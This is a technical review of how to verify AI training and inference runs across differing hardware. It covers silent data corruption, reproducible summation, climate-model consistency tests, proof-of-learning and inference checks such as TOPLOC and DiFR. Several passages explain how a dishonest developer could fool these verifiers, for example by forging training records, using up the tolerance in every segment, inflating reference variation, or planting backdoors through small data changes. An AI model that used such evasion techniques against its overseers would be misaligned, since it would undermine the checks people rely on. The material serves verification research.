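Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, trained large models on several kinds of accelerator. Its Ling Team described the work in *Every FLOP Counts* (March 2025), which covers models of up to 290 billion parameters. To decide whether two platforms agreed, the team checked that individual operations and larger parts of the model matched within a numerical tolerance, and that the loss curves were similar. These checks were enough for the team to continue training on cheaper chips, but too loose to show that particular weights came from particular data.

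Even a company with full access to its own systems can struggle to tell a hardware difference from a fault. Anthropic runs its Claude models on Google TPUs, Amazon Trainium chips and NVIDIA GPUs. In September 2025 it published *A postmortem of three recent issues*, about faults that had made some of Claude's answers worse over several weeks. The symptoms and their frequency differed between platforms, which made the causes harder to find.

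One of the faults involved number formats on TPUs. The model calculated token probabilities in BF16, but the compiler raised some operations to FP32. Two parts of the program could then rank different tokens as most probable, and the best token was sometimes excluded. A workaround for this fault had hidden another compiler bug, which sometimes made a fast approximate method for finding the most probable tokens return completely wrong results for certain batch sizes. Anthropic switched to an exact method. These faults affected inference rather than training, but Anthropic's regular evaluations missed them, so a verifier who relied on similar tests could miss comparable faults.

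### Silent data corruption

Silent data corruption can make an honest run fail an exact check even if the verifier has the right hardware, software and settings. Only the segment where the corruption occurred fails, because later segments start from checkpoints that already include the error.

In one ByteDance case, a single flipped bit sent a token to the wrong expert in a mixture-of-experts model. The job crashed about 30 operations later because two arrays had different sizes. Because the crash looked like a software bug, engineers working without OpGuard took 14 days to find the cause.

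Many corruptions never cause a crash. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) compared training on healthy machines with training on machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn because of silent corruption. *SDCs in the Wild* reports that they found the weights drifting severely even when the loss curve looked normal. In ByteDance's own test, altering a tenth of the values in training by 1 or 10 percent initially changed the loss by less than 5 percent.

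Standard hardware tests miss many defective chips. ByteDance found that synthetic tests missed more than 60 percent of them, and OpGuard identified 21 faulty machines that had all passed the manufacturers' checks. A chip may fail only in certain kernels or for certain ranges of numbers. Faults also develop with age. Of the 23 defective GPUs that ByteDance studied, only a quarter failed during testing before deployment, while 40 percent first failed after about a year.

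### How often corruption happens

A post on Computer Architecture Today, a blog about chip design, calls measuring the rate of silent corruption "a contradiction in terms", because nobody can count unnoticed errors. The published figures therefore cover only the incidents that companies detected.

- **Meta:** Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* gives 419 failures in the 54-day training run of Llama 3.1, on 16,384 GPUs. *SDCs in the Wild* cites Meta as attributing about 1.4 percent of failures to silent corruption in GPUs. This implies about six incidents, or one per 3.5 million GPU-hours.
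- **ByteDance:** Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, report 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs in 35 million GPU-hours, or one per 1.9 million.
- **Google:** *SDCs in the Wild* cites Google as seeing an event every one to two weeks in its TPU clusters. Without the number of chips, this cannot be converted to the same scale.

The first two rates are close, considering how differently the companies looked for faults. They can be used to estimate how often an honest developer would fail an exact check. If a segment uses G GPUs for t hours, and there is one incident per H GPU-hours, the chance that the segment contains an incident is about

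$$p \approx \frac{G\,t}{H}$$

In a run with 10,000 GPUs and 10-second steps, a 100-step segment would use about 2,800 GPU-hours. At ByteDance's rate, roughly 1 in 700 segments would contain an incident, so a 54-day run would have about seven affected segments. A verifier who replayed 50 random segments would find at least one affected segment in about 7 percent of honest runs.

Two bad segments among the 50 would occur in only about 0.2 percent of honest runs if incidents were independent. But incidents are not fully independent, because a faulty GPU can corrupt many steps before engineers remove it. A verifier should therefore treat one mismatch as a reason to investigate and be careful about treating two as proof of cheating.

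### Telling a faulty chip from a false record

Rerunning the disputed segment on the GPU that supposedly failed often will not show whether a developer's excuse is true. *SDCs in the Wild* reports that some defective GPUs gave a wrong result in every replay, while others did so in only 1 of 100 million. Lei and colleagues trained a small language model 50 times on a GPU known to be faulty, and only one run diverged.

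They then repeated the responsible matrix multiplication 920,000 times and saw three different wrong answers. They estimate the error rate at 2 in a billion, perhaps counting individual output values. It cannot be the rate per multiplication, since three errors in 920,000 would already be about 3 in a million. At either rate, the GPU would pass most short tests.

Replaying a run on fewer machines can also miss a fault. In one ByteDance incident, a fault appeared on 1,024 machines but not in a replay on 512, because the smaller group left out the faulty machine. Changing the number of GPUs can change how the software divides the work. When ByteDance ran the same training configuration on 64 and 128 healthy GPUs, the difference in losses was larger than the change a faulty GPU had caused. A failed network card can similarly change the losses in an honest run if the communication software responds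 by choosing another reduction order. ByteDance prevents this by fixing the communication method in advance.

A developer can avoid many of these disputes by catching faults during training. Lei and colleagues built AEGIS, which does this partly with a checksum. If C is the product of matrices A and B, and **1** is a column of ones, then

$$(AB)\mathbf{1} = A(B\mathbf{1})$$

AEGIS checks a matrix product AB by computing its row sums in two ways. It adds up each row of the finished product, and it also adds up the rows of B first and multiplies A by the resulting column, which takes much less computation than the full product. Rounding to BF16 can hide a real fault, so AEGIS sums the product while it is still in FP32 inside the chip. If the two results differ by more than a threshold, AEGIS saves the data it needs and repeats the suspect calculation when the GPU would otherwise be idle. It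 reports a fault only if the repeated result has different bits.

AEGIS also uses calculations that training already performs twice. To save memory, training software often discards values from the forward pass and calculates them again in the backward pass. With deterministic kernels, the two results should be identical, so AEGIS can detect faults by comparing them, with little overhead.

AEGIS slowed training by 0.86 percent on jobs with around 10,000 GPUs. After ByteDance deployed it, other methods found only one further incident, though they may also have missed some. When AEGIS confirms a fault, engineers can return to an earlier checkpoint and repeat the affected steps on healthy chips. A verifier could then reproduce those steps, and a developer who used such a system would have less reason to blame a mismatch on faulty hardware.

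## What scientific computing learned about results that change with the machine

Climate scientists, physicists and engineers had to deal with rounding differences long before AI developers did. When they move a large simulation to another supercomputer and the results change, they need to know whether a bug is the cause. Sometimes other people's money or safety depends on the results. Ahrens, Demmel and Nguyen (2020), in *Algorithms for Efficient Reproducible Floating Point Summation*, give the example of a contract under which several parties must agree on a simulation of a proposed building's safety in an earthquake.

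Some researchers changed the arithmetic so that every machine gives the same bits. Others accepted that the bits would differ and developed statistical tests to check whether the differences are larger than rounding alone would cause.

### Sums that do not depend on order

*Parallel Reproducible Summation* (Demmel and Nguyen, 2015) describes a way to add floating-point numbers that gives the same bits regardless of the order of addition, on any machine that rounds to nearest. The ReproBLAS linear algebra library uses this method. Ahrens and colleagues later extended the method to handle infinities and very large intermediate totals.

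The method divides the range of exponents into fixed bins, splits each number into slices, one per bin, and adds up each bin separately. All the slices in a bin are multiples of the same unit, and the bins are narrow enough that the computer can add many slices without rounding, so the order of addition makes no difference. To save work, the method keeps only the top few bins. The largest number in the list determines which bins those are, so this choice doesn't depend on the order either.

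Suppose a machine keeps three decimal digits and has to add 523, 4.56, −521 and 1.27, whose exact sum is 7.83. Adding from left to right gives 528, then 7, then 8.27. Adding from right to left gives 8. With one bin for multiples of 10 and another for multiples of 0.1, the slices are:

| Number | Multiples of 10 | Multiples of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 523 | 520 | 3.0 |
| 4.56 | 0 | 4.6 |
| −521 | −520 | −1.0 |
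| 1.27 | 0 | 1.3 |
| Total | 0 | 7.9 |

The answer is 7.9 whatever order the numbers are added in. It is also 7.9 if one processor adds the first two numbers, another adds the last two, and they then combine their bins. A third bin, for multiples of 0.001, would hold the leftover −0.04 and −0.03 and correct the total to 7.83.

For double-precision numbers, which have 53 significant bits, Ahrens and colleagues recommend three bins of 40 bits each. Each bin needs two stored numbers, one for the running total and one for carries, so processors exchange six numbers instead of one. If the largest of n numbers has size M and the exact sum is S, the error is less than

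$$n\,2^{-80}M + 7\cdot 2^{-53}|S|$$

The corresponding limit for ordinary addition is usually much larger, at n² × 2⁻⁵³ × M. Demmel, Nguyen and Ahrens (2015), in *Cost of Floating-Point Reproducibility*, added a million values of a sine wave, which cancel almost completely. The ordinary total had no correct digits, while the binned total had a relative error of about 10⁻¹⁵.

The method takes about nine floating-point operations and three bitwise operations per number, compared with one addition for an ordinary sum. Ahrens and colleagues cite measurements in which an earlier version took 1.2 to 1.6 times as long as conventional summation. Demmel and colleagues reported a slowdown of about 8 times for sums on one processor, and more for matrix multiplication. Their baseline was highly optimised code, which probably explains much of the gap.

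NVIDIA now offers binned summation in one of its GPU libraries, with three bins by default. This method guarantees the same total on different NVIDIA GPUs and takes 20 to 30 percent longer on large inputs. The library's default setting gives bit-identical results only on GPUs of the same type, because NVIDIA's software may divide the data into tiles of a different size on another GPU generation.

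NVIDIA's option covers sums but not matrix multiplication, which is most of the computation in training. Binning would be hard to add there, because a tensor core cuts off low-order bits inside a single instruction, before any software could sort the products into bins. A developer who wanted binned matrix products would have to avoid tensor cores. RepOps, a library for verifiable machine learning, fixes the order of operations instead.

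Demmel and colleagues suggested a compromise that could suit training better. The program divides the data into fixed-size blocks, processes each one with ordinary fast code, and uses reproducible summation only to combine the results. This could make a gradient independent of how many GPUs shared the batch, as long as every GPU computed each block identically. It would not make an A100 match an H100, because their results for each block would differ.

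### Vendor settings that fix results across processors

Chip makers also offer settings that restrict their libraries to a fixed order of operations. Intel's *Obtaining Numerically Reproducible Results* (2025) describes one for its mathematics library, which normally chooses different code for different processors. With this setting, results repeat if the program and the number of threads stay the same. Intel's *Getting Started with Conditional Numerical Reproducibility* describes a further setting that gives the same results on all Intel and compatible processors that support an old, widely available set of instructions.

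Intel puts the slowdown at 10 to 20 percent if the library can still use the processor's newest instructions. Restricting it to older ones can cut performance by more than half. *Reproducible and Accurate Matrix* reports greater slowdowns for an earlier version of the library, with large sums 85 to 93 percent slower and matrix multiplication 3 to 4 times slower.

Intel's shorter guide says that the setting gives the same results for selected operations on every Intel GPU, but the longer document guarantees this only for GPUs with the same product name and says that different kinds may give different results. A verifier should rely on the narrower guarantee until somebody has tested the broader one.

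### Testing whether a new machine gives the same climate

The Community Earth System Model (CESM) is a climate model with about 1.5 million lines of code. Its results are bit-for-bit identical when scientists repeat a run on the same machine with the same number of processors, but not when they run it on another machine. They used to check a new machine by simulating about 400 years of climate and asking a senior scientist to approve the results.

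A 1997 test by Rosinski and Williamson needed less computation. It changed the starting temperature very slightly and measured how fast the resulting difference grew over several simulated days. A new machine passed if its rounding differences grew no faster. Baker, Hammerling and colleagues (2015) explain in *A new ensemble-based consistency test for the Community Earth System Model* that this test stopped working because the newer atmosphere model amplified small differences so strongly that they exceeded the limits within a few time steps.

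Baker and colleagues therefore compared average climates instead of following individual differences. Their test has five steps:

1. Run 151 one-year simulations on a trusted machine, each with random changes of about 10⁻¹⁴ to the starting air temperatures.
2. Average each of 120 atmospheric variables over the globe and the year, and put them all on a common scale.
3. Use principal component analysis to turn the variables, many of which rise and fall together, into uncorrelated combinations. Keep the first 50.
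4. Run three one-year simulations on the new machine and calculate the same 50 combinations.
5. Count a combination as failed in a run if it is more than two standard deviations from the average of the original 151. The machine fails if at least three combinations each fail in at least two of the three runs.

Baker and colleagues chose these limits by simulation to give a false-alarm rate of 0.5 percent. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. A normally distributed value is more than two standard deviations from its mean with probability q = 0.0455, so the chance that one combination fails in at least two of three runs is

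$$3q^2(1-q)+q^3 \approx 0.006$$

With 50 independent combinations, the chance that three or more do so is about 0.35 percent.

The test mostly separated harmless changes from harmful ones. Five changes of compiler or settings on the trusted machine all passed, with at most two combinations failing. The researchers also altered 11 physical settings that they expected to change the climate. Ten of these changes failed the test, with 9 to 45 combinations failing.

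The exception was a change to horizontal diffusion, which smooths out small-scale motion. The change probably altered extremes such as heavy rainfall, but it passed because it barely affected the yearly global averages.

The test also caught real bugs. In an early version of the test, CESM failed decisively on one supercomputer, Mira, and passed on all the others. The cause was an error in the cloud-generation code that appeared only on machines that store the bytes of a number in the opposite order. Later, a new version of the sea-ice code, which its developers believed would not change the simulated climate, failed by about 19 combinations with each of three compilers, and the investigation found several errors.

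But three of nine other machine set-ups also failed, each by only four or five combinations. Baker and colleagues repeated the test on two of those machines, Mira and Blue Waters, and compared the results with four sets of 151 runs made with different compilers or settings. Some tests passed and others failed, so these were borderline cases. This may be because tiny changes in starting temperature do not produce all the variation that a different machine does.

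*The Fused Multiply-Add and Global Atmospheric Models* (Price-Broncucia, Baker and Duda, 2024) examines a case in which statistical tests repeatedly flagged runs that used the fused multiply-add instruction. The instruction is legitimate and usually more accurate than a separate multiplication and addition, so a statistical test can fail a legitimate run even when its designers have kept the false-alarm rate low.

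### A climate model that failed after a move

The European model EC-Earth3 is a clearer example of failure. Massonnet, Ménégoz and colleagues (2020), in *Replicability of the EC-Earth3 Earth system model*, ran two versions of it on a supercomputer in Reading and another in Barcelona. They had already repeated a one-year run of each version under fixed conditions and got bit-for-bit identical results.

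On each machine, they ran five 20-year simulations with slightly different starting sea temperatures. They measured how far each of 13 variables was from reference observations, then tested whether the distances on the two machines could have come from the same distribution. They compared distances at each grid point before averaging, because a global average can hide regional differences.

Version 3.1 failed on 4 of the 13 variables. The largest differences were around Antarctica, where the average September sea ice differed between machines by more than twice the range among runs on either machine. The saltiness of coastal water already differed on the first simulated day.

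Massonnet and colleagues suspect the river runoff code used an array without setting its initial values, so each compiler filled it differently. They did not confirm this, but version 3.1 also crashed whenever they told the compiler to stop at errors such as division by zero. Version 3.2 passed on all 13 variables.

Passing the test is weak evidence when there are so few runs. If the averages on the two machines were less than two standard deviations apart, the test would miss the difference at least a fifth of the time. Testing the slow parts of the climate takes longer simulations as well as more runs. Massonnet and colleagues cite a French study in which some variables needed about 70 simulated years.

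The climate model EC-Earth 3.1 was deterministic on each of two machines, and a bug in it became visible only when researchers compared the results from both. The researchers recommend assuming that a climate model will give different results on a new machine until a test suggests otherwise. The same assumption would be sensible for training software.

### Moving climate codes to GPUs

Many climate groups are moving their codes from CPUs to GPUs, which changes the order of additions and how functions such as exponentials are computed. In *The ensemble consistency test*, Price-Broncucia et al. (2025) extended the CESM approach to another atmospheric model, MPAS. They expect GPUs to make bitwise agreement harder or even impossible. *Validation-Centric AI-Assisted GPU Porting of a 250,000+ Line Legacy Weather Simulation Code* (2026) recommends checking both individual kernels and the whole program,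 since a difference that looks harmless in one kernel can build up over time.

Several groups have narrowed the problem by making as much of the comparison exact as they can. *An Ocean Model Ported by a Large Language Model* (2026) describes a translation of the ocean model FESOM2 from Fortran to C, and then to C++ that runs on both CPUs and GPUs. On a CPU, the C++ version matched the C version bit for bit, so any difference when it ran on a GPU had to come from the GPU. That difference was about a thousand times smaller than the one between the C and Fortran versions.

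*FESOM2-JAX v1.0* (2026) describes another version of the same model. An automatic test fails if a single bit changes in runs on one device. Runs on several GPUs agree only to within rounding, so the developers compare long-term averages and trends with the original model's.

Other groups first measure how much rounding affects the original model's results. *CLM-JAX v3.2.46* (2026) describes a GPU version of CESM's land model. Its developers ran the original ten times with changes of about 10⁻¹⁴ degrees to the starting soil temperature. The GPU version almost always differed from the original by less than those runs differed from one another. *FESOM2.8 in single precision* (2026) applies the same idea to number formats, comparing 60-year single-precision runs with double-precision runs that differ only in rounding or a tiny initial change.

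*Migrating a Legacy Scientific Application with an AI Coding Agent* (2026) illustrates why testing components separately is not enough. An AI agent translated the atmospheric model NICAM, and tests of individual components missed an error because the translation had left out a step. The researchers also ran a check outside the agent's control, comparing complete 10-day simulations with a set of runs of the original.

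### Repeating a result and rebuilding a program

In 2019, the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine proposed standard terms for repeated research. Reproducibility means getting consistent results from the same data, code, methods and conditions of analysis. Replicability means getting consistent results from separate studies of the same question, each with its own data. Other fields use the words differently. Massonnet and colleagues, following an older computing definition, use "replicability" for running the same code on another machine.

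In the National Academies' terms, a verifier who repeats a segment of training with the developer's data and code is testing reproducibility. Training a similar model on newly collected data would test replicability. A successful replication would support a claim that the method works, but it would be poor evidence of how the developer made a particular model.

Software developers have a stricter standard, the reproducible build. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026) defines it as a build in which anyone using the same source code and tools gets a bit-for-bit identical program. Projects such as Debian, Tails and NixOS have worked on this for years, because an attacker who controls the server that compiles a program can add malicious code that is not in the published source. If an independent rebuild has the same hash, the published source does produce that program, though the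 source itself may still be malicious.

Compiled programs can be compared without a statistical test, because compiling mostly rearranges symbols and does not add up long lists of rounded numbers. Hatta argues that AI models should meet the same standard of exact reproduction and cites a project that reproduced seven deep-learning models exactly. But very few organisations can afford to retrain a large language model, whereas a volunteer can rebuild most programs on an ordinary computer.

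### What carries over to AI training

A verifier could measure the normal variation between runs by repeating a short segment of training, since 151 full frontier training runs would be too expensive for anyone. If a training run has 500,000 steps, repeating one 100-step segment 154 times (151 reference runs and three tests) takes 15,400 steps, or about 3 percent of the original computing. Ten repeats, as in the land-model study, would take 0.2 percent. The verifier would need to measure the variation again in other segments if it changes during training.

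By the end of a simulated year of weather, small initial differences have stopped growing, and the test compares the stable averages that remain. In a training segment of only 100 steps, these differences may still be growing, so the verifier is in effect using the 1997 test, which stopped working when climate models became more sensitive.

Changing one bit at the start would also underestimate the effect of a different chip, which adds new differences at every step. If differences grow by 1 percent per step, the chip's effect after 100 steps could be up to about 63 times that of the one-bit change, so a verifier who set the tolerance from one-bit changes could reject an honest developer. It would be safer to measure the variation by repeating the segment on several types of chip, with the kernels that developers use.

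Climate scientists also know what they changed. *Specification and Verification for Climate Modeling* (2025) recommends statistical tests for changes that should not affect the science, such as a compiler upgrade. A verifier of AI training does not know whether the chip is the only difference or the developer also changed the data.

The people who run these climate tests mainly want to find their own mistakes. CESM's developers publish the reference statistics and the pass rule, which helps honest users. But a dishonest developer could use them to try many alterations in private and submit one that passed, or run the test ten times and submit the best three results. Nobody designed the diffusion setting to pass the CESM test, but it did, changing rare events while barely changing the averages. A backdoor in a language model would be designed to have much the same effect.

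More variation between reference runs means a wider tolerance, which would also help a dishonest developer. If the developer supplied those runs, it could use nondeterministic kernels to increase the variation and hide a false step within the wider tolerance. The verifier therefore has to make the reference runs itself and choose their kernels and chips.

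## Schemes that accept small differences

A verifier who cannot reproduce a developer's results exactly can still test whether the two sets of results are close enough. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) turned this idea into a complete protocol, and much of the later work builds on it or tries to repair it. Its main purposes were to settle disputes over who had trained a model and to check work that a model's owner had outsourced to other people's computers.

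### Proof-of-learning

The protocol changes nothing about training except the record-keeping:

1. The prover trains as usual and saves the weights every k steps.
2. For every step, the prover also records which training examples were in the batch, a hash of those examples, and settings such as the learning rate.
3. The prover encrypts this record so that only the verifier can read it, then signs and publishes it.
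4. The verifier checks the initial weights. They must either look like a random draw from the claimed distribution or come with a proof-of-learning of their own.
5. The verifier calculates how far the weights moved between consecutive checkpoints and picks the Q largest moves in each epoch.
6. The verifier repeats those segments, starting from the prover's saved weights. A segment passes if the result is within a distance δ of the prover's next checkpoint.

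The test of the initial weights is sensitive. It rejected a ResNet-20 image classifier after about seven steps of training and a ResNet-50 after one, when both were still barely better than guessing.

Jia and colleagues check the largest updates because updates in honest training tend to be small, so a false jump should stand out. Checking the largest update in each epoch found a single false jump, while checking one random update in each epoch would have had a 1 in 390 chance of finding it, since each epoch had 390 updates.

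The experiments trained ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 for 200 epochs, or 78,000 steps. Error was the distance between the original and repeated weights, as a percentage of the average distance between two independently trained models. Repeating a single ResNet-20 step gave an error of about 0.1 percent. Repeating the whole run with the same initial weights and data order gave an error of 95.5 percent, so the re-run ended almost as far from the original as an unrelated model. PyTorch's deterministic settings cut this to 57 percent but lowered accuracy by more than a percentage point, and they did not help with ResNet-50.

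The verifier's work depends on how often the prover saves the weights. If the verifier checks Q segments of k steps in each epoch of S steps, it repeats a fraction Qk/S of the training. Many developers already save once per epoch, and Jia and colleagues found that the honest error over one epoch was still well below the yardstick. But each epoch is then a single segment, so checking one segment per epoch means repeating the entire run. With ten checkpoints per epoch, the same check takes 10 percent of the original computing, but the prover has to store 2,000 checkpoints over 200 epochs. The verifier would also see practically all the training data, because the chance that an example is in none of the 200 checked segments is 0.9²⁰⁰, or less than one in a billion.

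Choosing δ is harder. Jia and colleagues say that it depends on the hardware, model, data and checkpoint interval, and that the verifier should calibrate it beforehand. As a rough guide, they suggest the average size of a few gradient updates. This limit is loose for short segments, because if the prover saves the weights after every step, the limit is about as large as the single update the verifier is checking.

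The paper describes its protocol as robust to variation in hardware, but it does not report distances for particular pairs of GPUs. Its theory also treats the noise at each step as an independent random draw, whereas two different chips, such as an A100 and an H100, will differ in the same way every time they run fixed kernels on the same inputs. A verifier therefore needs measurements for the actual pair of chips.

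### How much room a limit leaves

The distances in this example are invented. Suppose a verifier measures the gap between two results as a percentage of how far training moved the weights during the segment. Honest replays on the prover's type of GPU give an average gap of 0.10 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.02. On a second type the average is 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.06, and on a third it is 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.10.

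If a verifier checks 50 segments and wants 99 percent of honest developers to pass every check, each check can fail an honest segment only about once in 5,000 times. If the gaps are normally distributed, the limit has to be about 3.54 standard deviations above the average gap.

A model has so many weights that a deliberate change will usually be almost at right angles to the rounding difference. If the honest gap is h and the false change has size f, Pythagoras' theorem gives a total gap of √(h² + f²). With a limit L, the largest false change that passes is

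$$f_{\max}=\sqrt{L^2-h^2}$$

The last column of the table is for the case where the verifier and the prover use the same type of GPU, so h is 0.10 percent.

| GPU types that the limit must allow | Limit | Largest false change that passes |
|---|---|---|
| the prover's type only | 0.17% | 0.14% |
| the prover's type and the second | 0.51% | 0.50% |
| all three | 0.85% | 0.85% |

A single limit for all three chip types leaves about six times as much room as a limit for the prover's type alone. The verifier can avoid most of this extra room by setting a separate limit for each pair of chips and replaying on the type that agrees best with the prover's.

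A prover can also use the full tolerance again in every segment, because each replay starts from the prover's own checkpoint. Over 1,000 segments, false changes equal to 0.5 percent of each segment's movement, all in the same direction, could add up to five segments' worth of movement. Replaying more segments would not reveal this, since each one is within the limit. *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* (2026) draws a similar conclusion about AI workflows with several stages.

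### False records and the defenders' replies

Zhang and colleagues showed in 2022 that a false record could pass the proof-of-learning check. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) describes further weaknesses that let false records pass. Its eight authors include all seven who wrote the original proof-of-learning paper.

The original security argument relied on the claim that working backwards from a finished model to a plausible training record always takes at least as much computation as training. Jia and colleagues tested this on small models but acknowledged that they could state it only as a conjecture.

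The protocol is also designed to stop only people who use less computing than honest training would take. This makes sense in an ownership dispute, where a thief wants to avoid the cost of training. But a developer hiding forbidden data from a government might willingly use more computing than the original run did.

Choi and colleagues also try to stop this second kind of adversary. Their main defense against the false records is to stop the prover from freely choosing the initial weights and the order of the data. The prover hashes every training example, combines the hashes with a 32-bit number of its choice, and hashes the result to get a random seed, which determines both the initial weights and the data order. If the prover later alters one bit of one example, the seed changes, and the record no longer fits the claimed data.

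They report that their methods together catch all the attacks published up to that time, but they call the methods heuristic and do not claim a proof. Their argument that nobody could efficiently find a second dataset to fit the same record assumes a hash function that behaves like a perfectly random one, which no real function does. The defence also fails for reinforcement learning, because the model writes much of its training data during the run, so the prover cannot hash it in advance.

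### What a model remembers at each checkpoint

Choi and colleagues also found a way to check training data that does not require repeating any training. Just after a language model has trained on a piece of text, it predicts that text slightly better than similar text it has not seen. The advantage then fades as training continues. For an example d and a checkpoint W, they measure it as

$$M(d,W)=\text{average loss on held-out text}-\text{loss on }d$$

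If the record is true, M should jump at the checkpoint saved right after the model trained on d. A false checkpoint, or one paired with the wrong data, usually lacks this jump.

They tested this on a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters, trained on about 8.8 billion tokens with a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. On average, memorization of each segment's data was strongest at the checkpoint right after it, and testing 1 percent of the examples was enough to detect this. The effect was clearer in a model with a billion parameters but weaker near the end of training, when the learning rate is low. They estimated that their new tests take 1.3 percent as much computation as training.

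Numerical noise matters little here because the verifier only runs the prover's saved checkpoints forward, so rounding differences cannot build up from one training step to the next as they do in a replay. A different GPU may change the last digits of each loss, but the verifier averages over many examples and looks for a jump at a particular checkpoint. The verifier therefore doesn't need to use the prover's kernels or reproduce its results bit for bit.

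A variant of the test puts an upper bound on how much of the claimed data the developer skipped. The verifier finds the 10 percent of held-out examples on which the model improved least during the segment, then counts the claimed training examples on which the model improved as little. Skipped examples should behave like held-out text, so about 10 percent of them should be counted. If the count is only 2 percent of all the claimed examples, the developer skipped at most about 20 percent of them. In the GPT-2 experiments, this test could distinguish honest training from a run that skipped 5 percent of a segment's data.

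The memorisation test cannot find data that a developer added without declaring it, since the verifier has no examples to test. When Choi and colleagues added 50 percent more web text, or 5 percent computer code, to one segment, the test showed nothing unusual. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) also found that the test could not reliably detect added data.

Replaying the segment did reveal the additions, because the resulting weights were too far from the recorded ones. To replay a segment, the verifier again needs suitable hardware and a distance limit. Choi and colleagues ran all their experiments on NVIDIA A40 GPUs, so their results do not show how large the limit must be for another type of chip. They also warn that their methods would miss small additions of data and small changes to the weights, either of which could plant a backdoor.

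They suggest a partial solution for a verifier who lacks the prover's chips. The verifier could ask the prover to rerun a suspicious segment on its own machines, saving checkpoints more often. The verifier could then apply the memorisation tests to these shorter pieces, and repeat the process until the pieces are short enough for the verifier to check.

### Approximate checks of inference

Tolerance checks are easier to use on inference than on training. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) is designed to detect whether a company that runs an open model for customers has secretly changed the model, the prompt or the number format.

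For every 32 tokens it generates, the provider takes the 128 largest values from the model's last hidden layer and encodes them in 258 bytes. The verifier runs the finished text through its own copy of the model and compares its largest values with the provider's. The verifier can process all the tokens at once, which is up to 100 times faster than generating them one by one. Ong and colleagues use the largest values because rounding affects them least. Small values often result from two larger numbers nearly cancelling, which can leave mostly rounding error.

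The comparison treats exponents and mantissas separately. At least 90 of the 128 exponents should match. (The published algorithm uses 90 as the number of permitted mismatches, but the corresponding figure for the more precise FP32 is 120, which makes sense only as a number of matches.) Where the exponents match, the mantissas may differ by a mean of at most 10 units and a median of at most 8.

The table gives the largest average mantissa difference in honest BF16 runs of three models with 8 to 10 billion parameters.

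| Text generated on | Checked on A100 | Checked on RTX 4090 |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 5.06 | 4.68 |
| RTX 4090 | 6.30 | 4.03 |

The worst agreement was between two different types of GPU, but text generated on an A100 agreed slightly better with a run on an RTX 4090 than with another run on an A100. So much of the difference probably comes from something other than the type of GPU, such as generating tokens one at a time but checking them all at once.

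The check accepted all the honest runs and rejected every run that used a different model, an altered prompt or BF16 instead of FP32. The hardware tests used 400 prompts per model, so even with no failures, the true rate of false alarms for one model and pair of GPUs could be about 0.7 percent.

The limit of 10 could also let real changes pass. A BF16 mantissa has 128 steps, so a difference of 10 steps is between 4 and 8 percent of the value. Ong and colleagues acknowledge that the margin between FP8 and BF16 is small, and that they may be able to separate the two reliably only when the devices and attention kernels match. Their check also doesn't test how the provider chose the tokens. The provider could generate the text with a smaller model, then run the claimed model over it to produce valid values.

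*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) also checks the choice of tokens. A model's software usually picks each token by adding random noise to the scores of all possible tokens and taking the highest total. If the provider and the verifier use the same random seed, they add the same noise, so they should pick the same token unless rounding changes a close result. More than 98 percent of tokens matched in honest runs. When a token differs, the verifier measures how far the provider's choice scored below its own, then averages these gaps over many tokens.

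This method, Token-DiFR, needed at most 300 tokens to distinguish almost perfectly between honest output and the output of a model compressed to 4 bits. The provider does not need to store or send anything beyond the text. A second method, Activation-DiFR, compares compressed copies of the model's internal values. It needed two tokens to detect the 4-bit compression, but it does not check how the provider chose the tokens.

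Karvonen and colleagues also tested a single limit for two types of GPU. They pooled honest results from the A100 and the H200 and tried to detect four changes to the settings. For Llama 3.1 8B, the method detected all four within a few thousand tokens. For the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B, it had trouble detecting a rise in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1, because the differences between the GPUs had widened the range of honest scores. When the provider and verifier both used H200s, the method worked about as well on Qwen as on Llama.

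TOPLOC and DiFR check computations done with known weights, so they can support a claim about a test score or about the answers a model generated during reinforcement learning. They do not check whether the training program then correctly used those answers to update the weights.

### Tolerance checks for training in 2026

In *OVIG*, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) developed a tolerance check for fine-tuning and calibrated it on ten GPUs, nine from NVIDIA and one from AMD. The provider saves the training state at regular intervals and commits to all the saved states. A random draw then decides which intervals a committee of verifiers will replay.

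After the replay, each verifier has its own final weights and the provider's. Instead of comparing the weights directly, it uses each set to compute a gradient on the same batch of data, then compares the two gradients. If the weights differ by a small amount δW, the gradients differ by about

$$\Delta g \approx H\,\delta W$$

where H describes the curvature of the loss. A change to the weights in a steeply curved direction therefore affects the comparison more than an equally large change in a flat one. Su and colleagues claim to detect only deviations that show up in these gradients.

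They also check 23 percentiles of the absolute differences and 23 of the relative differences, each against its own limit, because a single distance can hide a large difference in a few places. They set each limit at three times the largest difference found in honest runs across the GPUs.

The tests covered two language models, an image classifier and an image generator. With limits set from the first 100 steps and no safety factor, at most 0.433 percent of the next 3,000 honest steps failed. At that rate, about 10 percent of honest providers would fail at least one of 25 checks, so the safety factor is needed. Differences between honest runs were largest early in training, so limits set then rarely reject honest work later, but they also leave more room for false changes.

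Su and colleagues' check rejected all the false records they tried when it included the safety factor. A limit on the distance between weights loosened as the checkpoints got further apart, and more of the false records passed.

The evidence on different hardware is encouraging but limited. Limits calibrated on one of three NVIDIA GPUs produced no false alarms on the other two. However, these tests replayed one step at a time, whereas the recommended interval is 2,000 steps, which gives differences between GPUs much longer to grow. Changing the dataset mattered more, as limits calibrated on a set of maths problems rejected 11 of 1,000 honest steps on a set of general instructions.

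Su and colleagues estimate that, for a training run of a million steps, saving a checkpoint every 2,000 steps and having five verifiers replay 5 percent of the intervals would add 14.3 percent to the computing. That is about a fifth of the extra computing they estimate for exact replay with rounding logs. The provider would store 46 GiB, compared with 91 TiB if it saved a checkpoint at every step.

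These estimates are for training a single matrix of 24.9 million weights inside a 4-billion-weight model, using an optimizer that keeps no running averages. If the provider trained the whole model with an optimizer that keeps two running averages per weight, the saved states would take about 22 TiB even at the longer interval.

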